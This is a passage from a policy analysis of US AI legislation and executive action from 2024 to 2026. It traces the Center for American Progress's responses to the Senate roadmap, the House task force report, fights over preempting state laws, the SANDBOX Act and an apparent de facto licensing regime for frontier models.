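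The harshest critics rejected the whole exercise. In the Open Markets Institute's *Senator Schumer's New AI Roadmap Falls Short*, Barry Lynn, who runs the antimonopoly group, called on the rest of Congress to ignore most of the recommendations and objected that the $32 billion might go to the corporations that already dominate AI. Demand Progress' *Statement on Sen. Schumer's AI Roadmap* dismissed "31 pages of vague recommendations" and urged the states to take the lead. The heads of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted momentum for regulation into an industry-dominated process. They and several other groups made the charge of industry favoritism that people often attribute to CAP. Five days after the roadmap, EPIC (2024) and 52 other organizations and advocates published a "shadow report" to counter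 what they saw as the roadmap's industry narratives.

CAP's view was closer to that of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. In *Senate AI Roadmap Identifies Critical Threats. Now, Congress Must Act*, the group's president, Robert Weissman, said the senators had done "a good job of highlighting key issues" but had endorsed few specific solutions.

Among the supporters, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, praised the roadmap as a "detailed guide to all major areas of AI policy". The group had campaigned for some of the roadmap's measures, including more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Like Gaspard, it wanted Congress to build on the roadmap with legislation. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, listed four recommendations that matched the Chamber's own requests: the research resource, semiconductor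 funding, more visas for skilled workers and a review of gaps in existing law. None would directly impose a new duty on companies that make or use AI. The technology industry group Chamber of Progress was pleased that the roadmap did not call for a single federal agency to regulate AI. CAP had asked for a designated regulator in August 2023.

The roadmap's defenders usually argue that a consensus document has to leave the drafting to committees. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group had said it aimed to complement the committees' work, since AI falls under so many of them. Two Republicans had to agree to every line, and most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so a stricter text might have had fewer signatures and no better prospects. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, called the roadmap a "high-level consensus document" and thought that educating senators had been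 valuable in itself. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) also described it as initial considerations for committees, while noting the criticism of its lack of detail.

This is a fair answer to anyone who expected a finished bill, but it doesn't explain why the senators could agree on a dollar figure and a named bill for research but on nothing similar for discrimination or testing. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had already written model legislation that the senators could have drawn on, with a ban on algorithmic discrimination, a duty of care and testing for bias before and after release. Most likely, the four agreed about spending but not about rules, which is roughly what Gaspard meant by "gaps in agreement".

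### The June report on existing authority

In June, CAP turned back to the executive branch and published *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* with Governing for Impact, a group that designs federal regulations. The report sets out more than 80 steps that the White House and the labor, education, housing and financial regulators could take under existing laws. Conner said in *CAP and GFI Detail Untapped Executive Authority To Regulate AI* that there was "no shortage of good ideas for regulating AI", but that action was "harder to come by".

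In a brief passage on Congress, CAP and Governing for Impact wrote that new legislation, "though vital", did not appear to be "imminently forthcoming". Congress had so far done little more than hold hearings. Schumer's closed-door forums, which they counted as eight although there were nine, had "culminated in a May 2024 AI white paper", and he intended to leave legislation to the committees. The House had not announced its task force until February 2024 and had "no clear legislative path". They quoted the senators' statement in the roadmap that existing laws "need to consistently and effectively apply to AI systems" in support of their own approach, and did not accuse Schumer of favoring industry.

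In 2020, under President Donald Trump, OMB told agencies to list the statutes that let them regulate AI, but apparently only the health department answered in detail. Conner renewed the request in April 2023. The June 2024 report was partly an attempt to compile these lists from outside government, so that an agency could see which section of which law might support a new rule.

The White House chapter's section on federal contracting shows how this was supposed to work. Shaw, Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues relied on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, the procurement law that Conner had proposed using a year earlier. It lets the president "prescribe policies and directives" that he considers necessary for economy and efficiency in federal purchasing. The council that writes the government's contracting rules could therefore require contractors to test automated management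 systems before using them and monitor them afterwards. Contractors would also have to tell employees about the systems, adjust them for workers with disabilities and follow rules on quotas and the pace of work. These requirements would serve efficiency because biased or stressful systems cause staff turnover, lawsuits and mistakes, which the government ultimately pays for through its contracts.

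Under the proposal, the warehouse company would have had to test the software and adjust the injured worker's quota if it held a federal contract. The proposal would not have banned automated firing, and it would have covered only federal contractors, which employ about one in five American workers.

Courts had accepted similar reasoning when they upheld anti-discrimination conditions in the 1970s and, later, a requirement that contractors check the immigration status of certain new hires. But three appeals courts had blocked President Biden's Covid-19 vaccination requirement for contractors' employees, and a Texas judge had blocked his $15 minimum wage for contractors in three states. Shaw and colleagues replied that an AI rule would regulate employers, not their employees' conduct, and would cost less than a general pay raise. The first point distinguishes an AI rule only from the vaccine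 requirement, since the minimum wage also applied to employers. The second is doubtful for quotas, because slowing the pace of work could cost a contractor as much as higher wages.

Another proposal would have covered employers without federal contracts. CAP's *Recommendations for the Department of Labor To Take Further Action on AI* suggested a rule under the Family and Medical Leave Act to stop employers from using leave records in software that makes employment decisions. If the warehouse worker had taken leave for her back, the software could not have counted it against her. But as Shaw (2024) explained in the chapter on the Labor Department, most federal labor laws protect only employees. A delivery driver who works as an independent contractor would not have this protection and could lose the job by losing access to an app.

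CAP and Governing for Impact acknowledged they had not analyzed the risk of lawsuits against each proposal. They also expected the Supreme Court to limit or overturn Chevron deference, the doctrine that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Court overturned it on 28 June 2024, which made it riskier to apply old statutes to new technology. CAP still thought AI legislation would be necessary.

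### After January 2025

The Biden administration left office without issuing the contractor rule. On 20 January 2025, his first day back, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Three days later, in an order published in the Federal Register (2025), he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of "global AI dominance".

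The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took down its guidance on AI in hiring, firing and promotion on 27 January, according to K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025). Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) lists a 2022 document explaining how disability law applies to automated hiring tools among those removed. Nelson had cited the commission's position in April 2023 as an example of existing authority. The commission's main AI page was still missing in March 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026). Trump also revoked a much older order requiring federal contractors to maintain affirmative action programs, and the Labor Department proposed in July 2025 to rescind the regulations based on it, according to another National Law Review article.

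The statutes did not change. The injured warehouse worker could still bring a disability claim, but she and her employer would no longer have the commission's explanation of how the law applied to the software.

Some rules on the government's own AI also survived. OMB replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, but the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* notes that agencies must still follow minimum risk management practices for "high-impact" systems. FedScoop found the new category similar to the Biden administration's "rights-impacting" one, and systems in it must also undergo testing and impact assessments. For private companies, Trump used executive power in the opposite direction from CAP's proposals. His Executive Order 14365 targets state AI regulation that the administration considers burdensome and fragmented, according to Taft's *Executive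 Order 14148*.

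## The House task force report and what Congress did next

In February 2024, three months before the Senate roadmap came out, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created a task force on AI. It had 12 members from each party, drawn from 20 committees. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair.

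The task force published its report on 17 December 2024. At 273 pages, it was almost nine times as long as the roadmap. DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) counted 66 findings and 89 recommendations. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) counted 85 recommendations.

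### What the task force recommended

Obernolte wanted existing agencies to regulate AI within their own fields. "In America, we believe in regulating outcomes, not tools," he said when presenting the report. He noted that the Food and Drug Administration had already issued nearly 1,000 permits for AI in medical devices, and he criticized countries that had created new bureaucracies and universal licensing requirements. The members also advised Congress against passing one comprehensive framework all at once. This approach conflicted with CAP's August 2023 proposal for a broad AI statute and a designated regulator, but it was compatible with its June 2024 report on existing authority.

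The task force asked agencies to disclose the data, software and models behind their use of AI, or at least their methods when the data had to stay secret. It wanted officials to "be wary of algorithm-informed decision-making". It also wanted less administrative burden, which could conflict with both of these aims.

The civil rights chapter has five recommendations. It recommends that people stay involved when AI contributes to highly consequential decisions, that agencies guard against discriminatory decisions, and that regulators have the expertise and resources to deal with AI in their fields. It also calls for some transparency for people affected by an AI system, and for technical standards to reduce bias, which it leaves largely to industry to develop. The recommendations on human involvement and transparency resemble two principles of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

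The House report was less ambitious on privacy and work. The members found that Americans have "limited recourse for many privacy harms", but recommended only better access to data "in privacy-enhanced ways" and privacy laws that are "generally applicable and technology-neutral". The four senators had at least supported a strong, comprehensive privacy law. The House members expected generative AI to assist people in most jobs rather than replace them. They recommended more science and technology education and standard job categories for AI work. On worker protections, they asked Congress to "monitor" how AI interacts with labor law.

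The task force endorsed no bills. Axios reported that members had disagreed over wording and that naming bills had become counterproductive. Obernolte said they did not all have to agree immediately, because "we've got some runway". The report therefore omits the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required companies to report bias assessments to the Federal Trade Commission. It also omits the AI Grand Challenges Act, which Obernolte and Lieu had themselves sponsored to reward research, so a lack of bipartisan support cannot explain every omission. Axios added that there was little incentive to finish any AI legislation just before Republicans took control in January.

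### Nelson's warmer reply

CAP responded that week in *CAP Commends Bipartisan Report on Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which included a statement by Alondra Nelson. She praised the task force for making clear that agencies "should be exemplars of AI's responsible use", for addressing civil rights, and for recommending ways to verify the origin of digital content. She also approved of the task force's view that everyone from developers to deployers shares responsibility for AI.

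Nelson said the report "makes clear that the next Congress must act on AI legislation". This was more her position than the task force's. The task force had given Congress a long list of recommendations, but many were for studies or reviews, and its chair had just said there was time.

She commended the "good faith conversations" between the parties "at a time when tech CEOs are starting to call the shots in Washington". She was contrasting the task force with the executives, not accusing its members of favoring them. She named no one, but may have been thinking of Elon Musk, whom Donald Trump, then president-elect, had recently chosen to help lead a drive to cut government.

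Nelson's change in tone is striking because she had criticized the Senate roadmap more harshly than Gaspard had. In her December statement, she praised the process and said the House report, which has a whole chapter on civil rights, reflected some of the values she had found missing from the roadmap in May. But she cannot have been responding to firmer legal commitments, because the House members proposed no binding rule that the senators had left out.

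The coming change of government probably mattered too, though Nelson did not give it as a reason. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and CAP was about to lose most of its influence over federal agencies. A report in which 12 Republicans accepted human involvement in important decisions would be useful to cite in 2025. Her mention of a "politically charged and polarized environment" fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

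### What became law

Several task force members had said that non-consensual intimate images needed faster action than other AI problems. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It is the kind of enforceable rule CAP wanted, but it covers only one narrow harm. Lawfare wrote in January 2026 that Congress had passed only one major AI bill since the release of ChatGPT.

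Most other AI legislation has been small. Members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nearly half of those laws were provisions in spending or defense acts, and none gave an agency broad power to regulate AI or banned a use of it. Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026) reported in April that Congress still had no comprehensive AI framework. In September, Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) described dozens of bills in both chambers, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow.

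Privacy legislation, which CAP wanted before any AI law or as part of one, did not pass either. In February 2025, a House Energy and Commerce Committee working group asked for advice on a privacy bill. Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst at CAP, responded with *4 Protections Congress Must Include in Federal Privacy Law*, published that April. The paper recommends that companies collect only the data they need to provide what a customer asked for, and then delete it. Exceptions would be narrow, and police would need a warrant or similar legal process to obtain data. People would be able to refuse tracking on all sites with one browser setting.

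Her fourth protection was a ban on high-risk uses of AI, including software that fires workers automatically, live biometric surveillance and social scoring. In May 2024, Gaspard had left open whether Congress should prohibit automated firing or only restrict it. Alvarez chose a ban but did not explain how much a manager would have to do before a dismissal no longer counted as automated.

Alvarez also criticized the technology industry much more directly than CAP had during the Senate forums. She wrote that the largest companies, mostly through trade associations, had consistently opposed strong privacy protections, and she urged the committee to reject their efforts. She exempted Microsoft, a longtime supporter of a federal privacy law. She criticized the working group itself for having only Republican members. She also objected to TechNet's view that privacy law should be technology-neutral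 and avoid outright bans. The House task force had also recommended technology-neutral privacy law, but Nelson had not mentioned that recommendation in her praise.

### The attempts to block state laws

While Congress debated, states passed their own AI laws. Companies that operate nationally complained about having to follow many different laws, and Republican leaders began looking for a way to override the state laws, a step known as preemption. The task force had described several forms of preemption, including a temporary ban on state action, but recommended only a study.

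| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Would have blocked most of them for ten years, or five in a late compromise | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| November 2025 | Preemption in the annual defense bill | Republican leaders considered overriding them | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Trump's Executive Order 14365 | Cannot repeal them, but directs officials to challenge some in court and draft a preemption bill | In effect |
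| June 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act | Would bar laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years | Draft for discussion |

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the Senate effort to pass the moratorium in 2025. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but only if their provisions concern the budget, so Cruz attached the moratorium to federal broadband money. CAP warned that his wording could put a state's share of the whole $42.5 billion program at risk, not just the $500 million the bill would add. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated the five-year compromise and then turned against it. According to FindLaw, only Thom Tillis voted to keep the moratorium.

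Alvarez examined that defeat in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, published in November 2025. She thought the moratorium lost 99 to 1 because of its drafting and the constraints of a budget bill, and that many senators might support a better version. She wrote that its definitions were broad enough to cover almost any computational tool, and that states could not easily have told a law that "regulates" AI from one that "facilitates" it. The Senate version also had no exception for criminal law, so it could have blocked prosecutions over AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

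She accepted that Congress may sometimes override state law, but wanted federal law to set a floor rather than a ceiling. If a federal law required companies to check hiring software for bias once a year, for example, California could still require two checks under a floor but not under a ceiling. From CAP's point of view, the 2025 moratorium was worse than a ceiling because it would have removed state rules without replacing them with any federal rule.

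Alvarez called the campaign for preemption "industry-driven". Large AI companies and their trade groups had asked the White House for it, and some had lobbied for the moratorium. Smaller companies also supported preemption because of the cost of complying with many laws, and Alvarez conceded that their concerns "may not be baseless". But she argued that large companies would gain at least as much, and that the industry had helped create the patchwork by opposing federal privacy bills. The lobbying is good evidence of who wanted preemption but weaker evidence for her claim that they wanted it to protect their market dominance, since avoiding 50 sets of rules would be reason enough.

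On 29 April 2026, CAP held an online event with labor, civil rights and consumer groups. In its announcement, *Preemption of State AI Laws Is Not the Path Forward*, CAP said the administration and Congress were pursuing AI legislation "focused almost entirely" on overriding state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026) quoted only speakers from the partner groups. Crystal Weise of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, said workers needed protection at the federal, state and local levels. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights cited polling in which 71 percent of Americans saw AI as a threat to jobs.

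CAP had noted reports that Obernolte was preparing a preemption bill. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their draft on 4 June. Besides freezing state laws, the 269-page draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that large developers would also have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

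Obernolte was now offering federal duties in exchange for preemption, which answered part of Alvarez's objection to the 2025 moratorium. The freeze was also narrower. A state law on how employers use hiring software would probably survive, because it doesn't target the development of AI models. House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates opposed it. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that no preemption law could pass without support from both parties.

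### How the SANDBOX Act would work

Cruz had meanwhile proposed to loosen federal rules as well, introducing the SANDBOX Act on 10 September 2025. A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a product under relaxed rules while the government watches the results. The House task force had asked Congress to consider sandboxes for financial services, but Cruz's bill would cover every federal agency.

Suppose a bank wants to use an AI model to decide who gets a credit card, but cannot explain why the model turns people down. Federal rules require lenders to give reasons, and the US Chamber of Commerce has recommended relaxing that requirement, according to Lawfare. Under Cruz's bill:

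1. The bank would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver, describing the benefits and risks of its product and how it would limit the risks.
2. The agency responsible for the rule would review the application. If it did not decide within 90 days, the waiver would take effect automatically.
3. If the agency refused, the bank could appeal to the director of the White House office, who could overrule the agency.
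4. The waiver would last two years, and the bank could renew it for up to ten.

During that time, federal agencies could not penalize the bank for breaking the waived rule. Customers could still bring existing consumer claims, as the law firm Steptoe noted in *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*. The waiver would apply only to regulations and guidance. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself entitles rejected applicants to reasons, so the bank might still have to give them.

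Cruz argued that American companies need freedom to experiment if they are to compete with China. In remarks quoted in IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership*, he said a sandbox would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe, to build, to compete" within "guardrails for safety and accountability". Some rules fit AI badly, such as transportation regulations, which often assume that a human is operating the vehicle. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework* collected endorsements from companies and groups including Dell and the Coalition for Health AI, which thought the bill could build trust that AI in health care was safe and effective. Lawfare observed that many of Cruz's arguments would support deregulating AI with or without a sandbox.

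Alvarez and Conner took that point much further in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published on 22 September 2026. They argued that the bill used innovation as a pretext and would create "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The bill's text supports the word "broad". In the version Congress published, a company could seek relief from almost any federal rule, including rules that a statute expressly requires an agency to write. Its product would only have to contain some AI, as much software did by 2026. If the Labor Department had adopted CAP's 2024 proposal to keep medical leave records out of employment software, an employer could have asked the White House to waive that rule.

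The "Trojan horse" charge is harder to establish, because it is a claim about motive and Cruz was open about wanting lighter regulation. CAP did not oppose all sandboxes, and in 2025 Alvarez had cited Utah's as one of several reasonable state experiments. Even the National Taxpayers Union, which favors AI sandboxes, argued in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) that the waivers were too broad, lasted too long and gave the White House too much power.

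The bill had not become law by February 2026, but similar provisions later appeared in the CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reported in August that civil rights, labor and consumer groups had asked the Senate to remove them.

### A voluntary framework that works like a license

By then CAP had a different worry about presidential power. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary program for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The order stated that it did not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access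 to them.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company said it did so at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a general launch. Early in August, the administration reportedly finished the framework but did not publish it.

Conner argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published on 6 August, that these steps amounted to a license in practice. The government was deciding which standards a model had to meet, who got early access and when it could be released to the public. OpenAI's agreement was formally voluntary, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner warned that a president could use this power to favor a company in which his family had invested, or to give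 one political party early access before an election.

The events support the central claim, at least for two leading developers. Anthropic lost the ability to offer its models, and OpenAI delayed a launch at the government's request and then waited for approval. Whether OpenAI complied out of fear is less certain, since it might have shared the government's security concerns. Because the framework was secret, outsiders could not tell whether every company faced the same conditions, and Conner's examples of favoritism were hypothetical.

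Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also described a de facto licensing scheme. The group pointed out that no law required developers' safety practices to be adequate, and said that all three leading companies had retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the previous two years. In September, an ethics watchdog sued for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

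Conner objected that Trump had acted against Mythos in secret and without explicit authority from Congress, though he allowed that the action itself "may have been legitimate". CAP had suggested in 2023 that Congress let the president temporarily remove a dangerous AI product from the market. Conner wanted a statute that would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. He described two new bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at this.

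### What CAP wants from the new Congress

Conner asked for hearings as soon as Congress returned from its August recess. If the current members would not hold them, he wrote, the subject "should be on the top of the list for the next Congress". That is CAP's most direct request to the Congress that takes office in January 2027. He also asked lawmakers to prohibit the most harmful uses of AI and address job losses, because he doubted that rules for frontier models would be enough to win public trust.

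Democrats won both houses in November 2026, so members more sympathetic to CAP will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. They can hold Conner's hearings without Trump's agreement, but passing a law will require his signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expected the threat of a veto to push Congress toward lighter regulation. That threat could be an even greater obstacle to Conner's frontier statute, since Trump would have to approve limits on a power he was already using.
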